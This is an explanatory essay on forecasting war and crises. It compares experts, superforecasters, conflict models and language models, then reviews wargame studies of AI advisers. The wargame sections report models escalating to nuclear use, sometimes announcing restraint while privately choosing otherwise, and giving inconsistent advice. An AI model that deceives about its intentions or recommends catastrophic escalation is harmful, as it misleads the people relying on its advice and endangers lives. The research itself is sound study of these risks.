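People often think they have found a broken leg, a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, when they have not. Suppose a formula is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no forecasts. An expert who overrules it in five cases because of a decisive fact, and is right each time, raises the score to 75. If the expert also overrules it on a hunch in 20 other cases, and the formula was right in 14 of those, the score falls to 67. That is three fewer than the formula got right alone, even though the expert was right about every real broken leg.

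A real broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question. The advisers can check whether the rival held its exercise in previous years and whether this year's troop movements follow the same plan. The exercise is slightly less decisive than a broken leg, because the rival could use it as cover for an attack. An adviser's certainty that the rival's president would never risk a war is hard to verify and doesn't come close to settling the question.

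Unlike a fixed formula, a language model can take account of a report about the exercise, but it can also give too much weight to a persuasive story, as an adviser can. When it makes exceptions, it may lose some of the consistency that made the simple formulas successful.

### When experience makes an expert

Expert intuition is sometimes reliable. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined why their views differed and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the situation has regular patterns that a person could learn and the person has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is not a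 reliable sign that either condition holds.

Experienced nurses can meet both conditions when they sense that a premature baby has an infection, because they see many babies and soon find out which were ill. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts generally don't meet them.

Parts of warning work do have regular patterns. Schweitzer describes an early use of Bayes' theorem to identify military units from photographs. Analysts might judge that they have a 90% chance of seeing a group of ten tanks if the unit is a motorised rifle battalion, but only a 10% chance if it is an infantry unit. An expert or a formula can become good at this task because armies organise their units in standard ways, and analysts could later improve their estimates by studying units whose identity they knew. Similarly, the Center for the Study of Intelligence says that analysts can judge a division's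 combat readiness by agreed procedures.

A government's decision to attack is much less regular than an army's preparations. Any invading army needs fuel and ammunition, but one leader may go to war over an insult that another would ignore. Schweitzer wondered whether an Israeli minister who called troop movements "strictly precautionary" meant something different from one who called them strictly defensive. No collection of past statements and attacks was large enough for him to find out.

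Feedback is even scarcer. The Center for the Study of Intelligence notes that analysts get little of it systematically, and that even when a predicted event happens, they usually can't tell whether it happened for the reasons they gave. Warnings are harder still to check, because a good one can prevent the attack. If the leader orders an alert tonight and the rival stays at home, the advisers won't know whether the alert deterred an attack or none was coming. The analyst who said 85% in 1969 learned only that no attack came in September, not whether he had misread the evidence or had been right about a danger that passed.

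So the advisers' intuition about the rival's intentions doesn't deserve much trust, however long they have served. Kahneman and Klein thought formulas often do better than people where patterns are weak, because a formula can use a weak sign consistently. But finding out which weak signs are useful takes past cases with known outcomes, so the lack of past wars hurts a formula with fitted weights as well as the advisers. An equal-weight formula requires only a judgement of whether each sign makes an attack more or less likely, which experts may be able to supply. But without some record of how often such signs have come before a war, the leader can't use it to estimate whether the chance of attack is 2% or 29%.

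Forecasters can get some of the missing feedback by predicting many smaller events, such as border clashes, ceasefires and elections, whose outcomes become known within months. Forecasting tournaments do this on a large scale and put the same questions to people and machines.

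## How well people and machines forecast wars and crises

A forecasting tournament asks for the probability of many events, waits to see which of them happen, and scores the answers. The usual measure is the Brier score. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. The score for each question is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and a forecaster's overall score is the average. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Three answers to the leader's question would score as follows:

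| Forecast chance of attack | Score if the rival attacks | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 29% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 29% should expect a score of about 0.21 for saying so and a worse score, about 0.28, for saying 2%.

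A Brier score is hard to interpret without another score on the same questions to compare it with. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time. Lower scores are better, but a score below 0.25 doesn't always show skill. If only 10% of the events in a tournament happen, someone who answers 10% every time scores 0.09 without reading the questions.

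### The human record

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether something would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts were less well calibrated than someone who gave each answer an equal chance. About 15% of the outcomes they called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not. Simple rules that extended recent trends did better than the experts.

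Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than outside it, which should worry a leader whose advisers have spent their careers studying the rival. Style of thinking mattered more than specialization, and experts who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds did better than those who relied on one big theory.

The US intelligence agencies then paid for a tournament in which research teams competed to find the best ways to collect and combine geopolitical forecasts. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. According to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), it had over 9,000 participants and 600 questions. Each year the project put its most accurate 2% or so of forecasters into teams and called them superforecasters. Most of them stayed accurate in later years, so their success was not just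 luck. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 finding by Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Tetlock, Mellers and two colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from the tournament to test whether precise numbers are worth having. They rounded the forecasts as if forecasters could use only a few phrases, such as "unlikely" or "very likely". Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. This was true even when they excluded forecasts with extreme probabilities or short deadlines.

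If a forecast is well calibrated, rounding it worsens its expected Brier score by the square of the change in probability. Rounding 29% to 30% adds only 0.0001 to the score, while rounding 2% to 10% adds 0.0064. Words are much coarser than rounded numbers, since American intelligence guidelines use "unlikely" for anything from 20% to 45%. A leader who would act at 35% or above couldn't tell from that word whether to act. The study supports letting good forecasters use exact numbers, but it doesn't show that the program is a good forecaster.

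### AI forecasters in 2026

The best-known comparison of people and machines is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists its 2024 scores, where lower is better, as 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best language model, which could see a crowd's forecasts. The models soon overtook the public. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in about a year. But superforecasters still led every model in October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025).

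By July 2026, the superforecasters had largely lost that lead. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from the startup Cassi AI came closest to them overall. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and has several models make forecasts, then uses another model to produce the final answer. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still fall at least this far behind them by chance about 41% of the time. The differences between the superforecasters and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also not statistically significant.

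Half of the ForecastBench score comes from questions about data series, such as share prices and counts of violent events. The other half comes from questions taken from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the second set of questions, which often require judgement about unusual events.

The human data in this comparison are weak, however. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 on different questions from the machines, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. *The copier line* counts only 57 resolved market questions behind the superforecasters' score, against 521 data questions, though the two types of question have equal weight.

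Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although teamwork and updating are part of their method. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but it also raises the serious problem that a program can score well by repeating what human traders think. Forecasts from one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices available to it. Such a program would help the leader less, because the most important reports tonight are secret and market prices may not reflect them.

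Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares people and machines on the same questions at the same time. In its tournament from January 7 to April 15, 2026, 173 AI bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the best bots into one team and the professionals into another. The bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots did worse. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored −20.03.

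Combining bots improved their forecasts. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. The professionals also looked stronger as individuals, with nine of the ten earning more total points than any bot. A leader could likewise consult several strong programs instead of one.

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, describes such wins as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. The people who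 enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

AI has an advantage when time is short. A superforecaster team can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company offers a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. The leader has eight hours, so the program has to forecast better than the leader's advisers, rather than better than a superforecaster team. On ordinary geopolitical questions, a good AI forecaster probably would.

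### Forecasting a war as it begins

The Metaculus tournament included questions on how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares. There is much less evidence on geopolitics alone. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket without giving them any news. Only 34 questions about geopolitics resolved after the models' training data ended. On those, Claude Opus 4.1 scored best (0.102) and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored worst (0.229). The newer model may be worse at geopolitics, but with only 34 questions, a few surprising outcomes can change the ranking.

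*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested language models on a problem closer to the leader's, using the war that began when the United States and Israel struck Iran on February 28, 2026. The study gave the models the news available at 11 moments and asked 42 questions about what would happen next. The first moment was the day before the strikes, when American forces had gathered in the region and talks were continuing in Geneva.

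All the models identified a risk of imminent strikes, but their forecasts differed when the researchers asked separately whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave this a higher chance because mediators had reported progress and the build-up could be a way to gain leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a much lower chance, on the grounds that deploying so many forces had created pressure to use them. The models had identical evidence but disagreed in the same way as the leader's two advisers.

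Claude was closer to what happened, but that is one success in one war. The 42 answers are also much less informative than answers about 42 separate wars would be, because they all depend on how the same few governments behaved. The researchers chose moments from a crisis that did become a war, so a model that always predicted the worst would have looked accurate on the first day. A fair test would also have to include crises that ended peacefully, where such a model would raise false alarms.

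Forecasters use the term "conditional question" for questions such as how an alert would change the chance of an attack. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. The program's 29% may therefore be more reliable than its estimate of what happens after an alert.

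### Where fighting continues and where it starts

Statistical models of conflict have a longer record than language models. One of the best known came from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Jack Goldstone and colleagues used only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. The model distinguished countries that would become unstable from those that wouldn't with over 80% accuracy, two years in advance.

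That accuracy still allows many false alarms. Suppose 3 of 160 countries are about to become unstable, and the model correctly classifies 80% of those countries and 80% of the rest. It will flag two or three of the real cases and about 31 of the other countries. Such a list could help a government decide where to send more analysts, but a country's presence on it would hardly justify an alert.

The model also became less accurate. Drew Bowlsby and colleagues found in *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020) that it performed best in 1995–2004, the period its creators used to test it, and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings did not fully explain the decline. The causes of instability seem to change over time, so a model can pass a fair test on new cases and still predict poorly a decade later.

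The leading public system is VIEWS, developed by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. It uses machine learning to forecast deaths in armed conflict each month, up to three years ahead. For 2026 it projected the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, all of which had already seen fighting. Hegre (2020) found that the system's published forecasts for July 2018 to December 2019 performed well compared with earlier tests, and its next forecasts showed near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

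Predicting that a war will continue helps an aid agency decide where to send food, but a leader in a crisis needs to know whether a war will start, which is much harder to predict. Hegre (2023), in slides about the VIEWS forecasting system, wrote that the system works well for current conflicts but that "Forecasting onset of conflict is very hard".

Adding even large amounts of other data to the history of violence improves forecasts only slightly. The model in *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) used just past patterns of fighting, yet only the best combination of VIEWS models beat it, by a small margin. Given one place with fighting and one without, the *Currents* model would rate the first as riskier 93% of the time. But because fighting was rare, its average precision was 0.27, meaning that roughly three-quarters of its warnings would be false, averaged over stricter and looser warning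 thresholds. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports better results than earlier systems for small areas of Africa and the Middle East, again using only past conflict.

The VIEWS team has also run competitions. In the first, researchers had to predict changes in the number of deaths. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* emphasises that models could beat a simple baseline. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) are less positive in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, reporting that most of the models did worse than a forecast of no change. Even the sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

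In the second competition, 13 teams forecast deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. They had to give a probability for each possible number of deaths, because an average can hide a small chance of many deaths. For example, a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none gives an average of 1.2 deaths, the same as an 80% chance of one death and a 20% chance of two.

In February 2025, PRIO reported that a benchmark called Conflictology was leading the rankings. It treats each of a country's monthly death tolls from the past 12 months as equally likely in any future month. This works well where fighting is continuing and in the many countries that remain at peace. But if a country has had no fighting in the past year, the method predicts no deaths with complete certainty. It would estimate a 0% chance of war tonight with a rival that had been at peace, however many troops were at the border.

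A rule like this can win partly because peace is so common. Hegre and colleagues note that 87% of monthly country records show no deaths. When events are this rare, the less useful forecast can even get the better score. Suppose one crisis in 100 ends in an attack. A program that always forecasts a 0% chance of attack gets an average Brier score of 0.0100. A second program forecasts 40% before the real attack and 10% in each of the other 99 crises, and gets 0.0135, which is worse. But with an alert threshold of 20%, only the second program would warn of the attack, and it would raise no false alarms.

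### Too few great-power crises to score

A few test cases might be enough to judge the program. Suppose it had estimated a 29% chance of attack in each of ten separate crises, and no attack had followed. If 29% were right every time, the chance of seeing no attack in all ten would be only about 3%, so the leader would have good reason to distrust the program.

Lower probabilities require many more cases to check. The leader would need more than 300 crises without an attack to get equally strong evidence that a risk is below 1% per crisis, and no two nuclear powers have had nearly that many. Researchers could add crises between smaller states, but a program that is accurate about border clashes may be less reliable in a confrontation where either side could destroy the other.

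An excellent average score can hide serious errors. A program might answer 1,000 questions and be perfectly calibrated on 990 of them, but the other ten could be military crises to which it gives a probability of 29% when the real chance is 2%. Those ten errors would worsen its expected Brier score by less than 0.001. By comparison, the superforecasters' lead over the best AI was once 0.017, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. A program could therefore top the leaderboard and still give the kind of false alarm that the annual exercise might cause tonight.

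Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened and adjust a little for the present case. They win tournaments this way, but the method can fail when the world changes quickly. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of AI, whose progress the best human and machine forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Forecasters may likewise be too slow to notice when a previously restrained government has just decided on war.

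Tournament forecasters also have more time than a leader in a crisis, often days or weeks, and they can choose when to revise an answer. Their evidence is mostly public, and few governments try to mislead the bots that forecast on Metaculus. AI copes well with a shorter deadline, but its tournament scores are weak evidence of how well it would handle secret reports that an enemy may have planted.

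Developers can get more cases by replaying old crises. They can give an AI forecaster only the information available on a past date, change its instructions and run it again as often as they like. But a language model's training data includes how the Cuban missile crisis ended. Li, Li and Zhou cite evidence that a model told to ignore such information doesn't behave like one that was never trained on it, so they used a war that began after the models' training. Invented crises avoid this problem, but nobody can check forecasts about them against what a real government did.

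## Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models into invented crises, mostly to see what the models would do rather than how well they forecast. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, recommending an action takes judgement as well as prediction, because it requires weighing how bad each mistake would be. The leader in the scenario may want only a probability, but an aide with a language model and eight hours available is likely to ask it whether to order the alert.

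This work began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024). According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), in that study one model at a time played eight nations over 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over a game, and their decisions to escalate followed no predictable pattern. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less harmful. No people played the game, so the study couldn't show whether they would have done better than the models.

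### The same crisis for models and experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared how people and language models played the same crisis game. They recruited 107 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and put them in 21 teams to advise a US president. In the game, many small Chinese militia boats faced an American carrier group near Taiwan. The teams first recommended when the American ships could fire and how to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams planned what to do next. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the game by simulating whole teams, including their discussions.

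For 13 of the 21 possible actions, the study found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose them. For GPT-4, the same was true of 8 actions. With only 21 human teams, the study could have missed some fairly large differences.

In the first move, GPT-3.5 chose to let the AI weapon fire by itself more often than the experts did, and GPT-4 more often chose to let it select targets. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models were more likely to escalate at this stage. However, both models also chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts, which is de-escalation on the study's own scale.

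The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation. Adding these to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, perhaps because it gave so much weight to the first priority. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it became less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire.

The models were poor at representing different kinds of people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they should discuss their options. A leader who asked such a model how a particular rival would react to an alert might get much the same answer as for any other rival.

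### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn had three steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
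2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would really do.

Both sides moved at the same time, each choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each option had a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. The side that chose the higher-scoring action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

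Payne also added accidents. When a side chose an option involving nuclear weapons, even just a threat, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with an option one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at the deadline won. Only the last column of the table includes games that models played against themselves.

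| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | Actions that matched the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 50% |

GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and kept its word when there was no deadline, and its opponents took advantage. A deadline made it far more aggressive, the largest change of any model tested. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn and won by using a tactical nuclear weapon, reasoning that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

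GPT-5.2's opponents often failed to predict its escalation. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Israel's head of military intelligence made a similar mistake in 1973, when he expected President Sadat to hold back because Sadat had done so before.

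The deadline may not fully explain the change, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, the briefing described defeat as the end of the nation's independence and told the models that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the two effects, but thinks the deadlines mattered most. In earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 had held back even when told that its survival depended on striking first. The cleanest test would be to run each scenario many times both with and without a deadline.

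In the game, a side that was behind at the deadline lost for certain, but the leader does not automatically lose anything when the eight hours are up. An aide should make that clear when describing the deadline to a model.

In one scenario close to the leader's problem, both sides received a warning that the other was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, launched an all-out nuclear attack on turn four. Claude, playing the same scenario against Gemini, wrote that its intelligence about the opponent had "significant gaps". It began by ordering its forces back to their pre-crisis positions, and it eventually won.

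No model made a concession in any game, although eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules help to explain it. A side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, and one side's gain was always the other's loss, whereas in Schelling's game peace was the best result for both players. Payne's game therefore could not show whether the models would have accepted a good compromise.

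### What the 95% figure counts

According to many reports of Payne's study, the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The paper gives that figure for two different measures. One passage gives it as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which could be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Another gives it as the share of games with "tactical nuclear use", which Payne defines as any action with a score of 450 or more. That definition includes two options that only threaten attacks on cities.

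Payne appears to count three cases in which a side made one of those threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If 20 of the 21 games reached a score of 450, at least 17 of them should have included a nuclear strike, which would put the share of games with nuclear use between 81% and 95%.

Some of those strikes may have been accidents. A post on the website LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents in Payne's games could only make an action more severe. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In those two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and a set of tactical strikes. Payne acknowledges this, but elsewhere describes GPT-5.2 as willing to go to all-out war. The post adds that even the most aggressive model chose a tactical strike or a more severe option in no more than 11%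 of its actions.

Even if players rarely choose a nuclear strike on any given turn, most games can still include one. An average game had about 16 turns and two players, so about 32 choices. If each choice had a 5% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, about 81% of games would include at least one. Similarly, if a government consulted a model many times during a long crisis, the chance of getting at least one recommendation for a nuclear strike would grow with each consultation, though people could still reject the advice.

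### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. About half dealt with escalation, and the rest with arms control, building nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from building them. The researchers varied which state the model was advising and added sentences to some scenarios, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

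In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat rather than use. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

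The models' answers depended heavily on which state they were advising. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This gap may reflect real differences between states rather than bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike had smaller effects, of up to about 8 percentage points.

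The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | All five answers agreed | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
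| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

An adviser who gives their usual answer to a question 85% of the time has about a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of giving it five times in a row. The benchmark's overall result is therefore roughly what we would expect if models departed from their usual answer about one time in seven, though some questions produced much more disagreement than others.

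An aide who asks a model once cannot know whether the answer is the one it usually gives. If a model recommends an alert 70% of the time, two aides who ask separately will get opposite advice 42% of the time. The leader might take this for a real disagreement about the evidence. An adviser who wants a particular answer can also easily get it by asking repeatedly. If a model recommends a first strike in 10% of its answers, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once.

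This weakens one of the main arguments for using a machine, because a language model may lack the consistency that helped simple formulas beat experts. People are inconsistent too, but no human experts answered the benchmark's questions, so the results can't show whether the models were less consistent than experts.

Users can make a model more consistent by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which allows a good deal of variety. They also shuffled the order of the options each time, which may have caused some of the disagreement. But at a low temperature, a model can give its most likely answer every time even when another answer was almost as likely, so users don't see that the choice was close. Consistency also doesn't make an answer right or safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation,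 and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

A better method would be to ask the model many times and give the leader all the results, because the reasons behind the answers may be useful. If seven answers out of ten favour an alert, perhaps those seven assume that the four warning signs are independent, while the other three are based on the possibility of an exercise. The leader would then know to check whether an exercise is under way. The split doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that an alert is right, let alone a 70% chance of attack.

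### Games in which the models held back

Other games have produced much less escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game they ran with AI players at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Two nuclear states, Red and Blue, had a long-running border dispute. In the first version, the two sides made non-operational nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided escalation. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

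League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the differences in results could be partly luck. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players set their own goals in the first two versions, and in all three they could write any move instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

In December 2023, George Mason University compared GPT-4 with a team of people playing senior US officials. Jaffer and Jones (2024) report in *Artificial Instinct* that the human team was much more confrontational. The simulated crisis began when an American destroyer broke down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces blocked other ships from helping it. The human team threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4's responses favored defensive measures and high-level diplomacy.

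The organisers' staff played a separate version of China against each team. China backed down when it faced the human team, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked two groups of Taiwanese-held islands to prepare for an invasion. Jaffer and Jones think GPT-4's caution may have encouraged the attack, but this was a single game. The staff playing China were also Americans, and they were not fully separated from the human team's discussions.

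This game and the one with 107 experts both involved GPT-4 and an American carrier group near Taiwan in 2026, and Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution helped design both. Yet in one study the model was more cautious than people, while in the other it was at first more willing to escalate. Whether AI appears more aggressive than people can therefore depend on details of the game that have little to do with the model.

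GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a public communications campaign, none of which the human team had considered. Team members said afterwards that they would often have adopted GPT-4's ideas if someone had suggested them. The model also did not answer some of the questions it was asked, and it mostly kept to its original priorities as the crisis changed.

In November 2025, George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, a crisis over a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships, banned some oil exports, protested at the United Nations and staged media footage, but it did not make a nuclear threat at any point in the game.

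Experts on Russia recognised many of these tactics but found ChatGPT too logical and measured. The real Kremlin takes more risks and sometimes reacts disproportionately. Wolfe attributes the difference partly to the instructions, which included a penalty for escalation and little about President Putin's personality.

If a leader used a model to predict how a rival would respond to an alert, and the model simulated every rival as calm and calculating, it might underestimate the chance of an attack after the alert and make a dangerous alert look wise.

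### Reducing escalation with a few words

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They repeated a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with relatively little safety training. They ran the game ten times with each change. The average escalation score was 6.37 without any changes.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
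|---|---|---|
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, cutting the score by 8%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation eliminated nuclear attacks, though they were already rare. Every version still escalated to some extent.

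The effect of temperature fits a pattern in the nuclear benchmark, where about 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. Part of the apparent aggression in at least some models may therefore come from occasional unusual answers, which a lower temperature would make rarer.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results support only the narrower claim that users can make a small model escalate less in one game. They did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that never resisted would score very well. And if fewer than 50 words can halve escalation, a careless or hostile instruction might increase it just as easily.

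### Why the models escalate

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which are compatible with one another.

Some models appear to be more aggressive than others. Jensen and colleagues gave every model the same escalation prompts, so the wording of the questions can't explain why 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until it faced certain defeat, but nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this.

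Another explanation is the text that models learn from. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argued in War on the Rocks that this text contains a lot about coercion and the logic of nuclear war, and comparatively little about de-escalation. That could explain a tendency that many models share, but not why they differ so much. League and Dawson saw what may be a similar effect in games about the Napoleonic Wars. France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game, as if the model were reproducing the historical record.

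League and Dawson favour a third explanation, that the game's design causes the escalation. Payne's rules rewarded the side that escalated further, while the instructions in the Arctic game penalised escalation, and the models behaved accordingly. Red also changed its behaviour after it received a goal, which supports this explanation. But game design can't be the only cause, because the models behaved very differently from one another under Payne's rules.

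League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate some of these effects. It would use one version of one model in one scenario and vary only whether the players choose from a list and whether they receive a goal. They think a few hundred runs would be enough.

Even if the game caused the problem, a real crisis could too, because a real government also has goals. A model might give a leader's aides very different advice if they asked how to avoid a war than if they asked how to make the rival withdraw its troops. The aides should ask both questions and compare the answers.

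### Judging advice without a right answer

Nobody can score a recommendation to make a nuclear threat the way tournaments score forecasts, because the crisis is invented and experts disagree about what the state should do. Jensen and colleagues therefore did not label any answers as correct, so their figures show how often each model recommends a nuclear option but not how often that recommendation is wrong.

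Less escalation is not always better. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model because of its restraint, and GPT-4's caution may have encouraged an invasion. In the scenario, an alert is the right advice if the chance of attack is 29%, and waiting is right if it is 2%, so a program that nearly always gives the same advice would be right in one case and wrong in the other.

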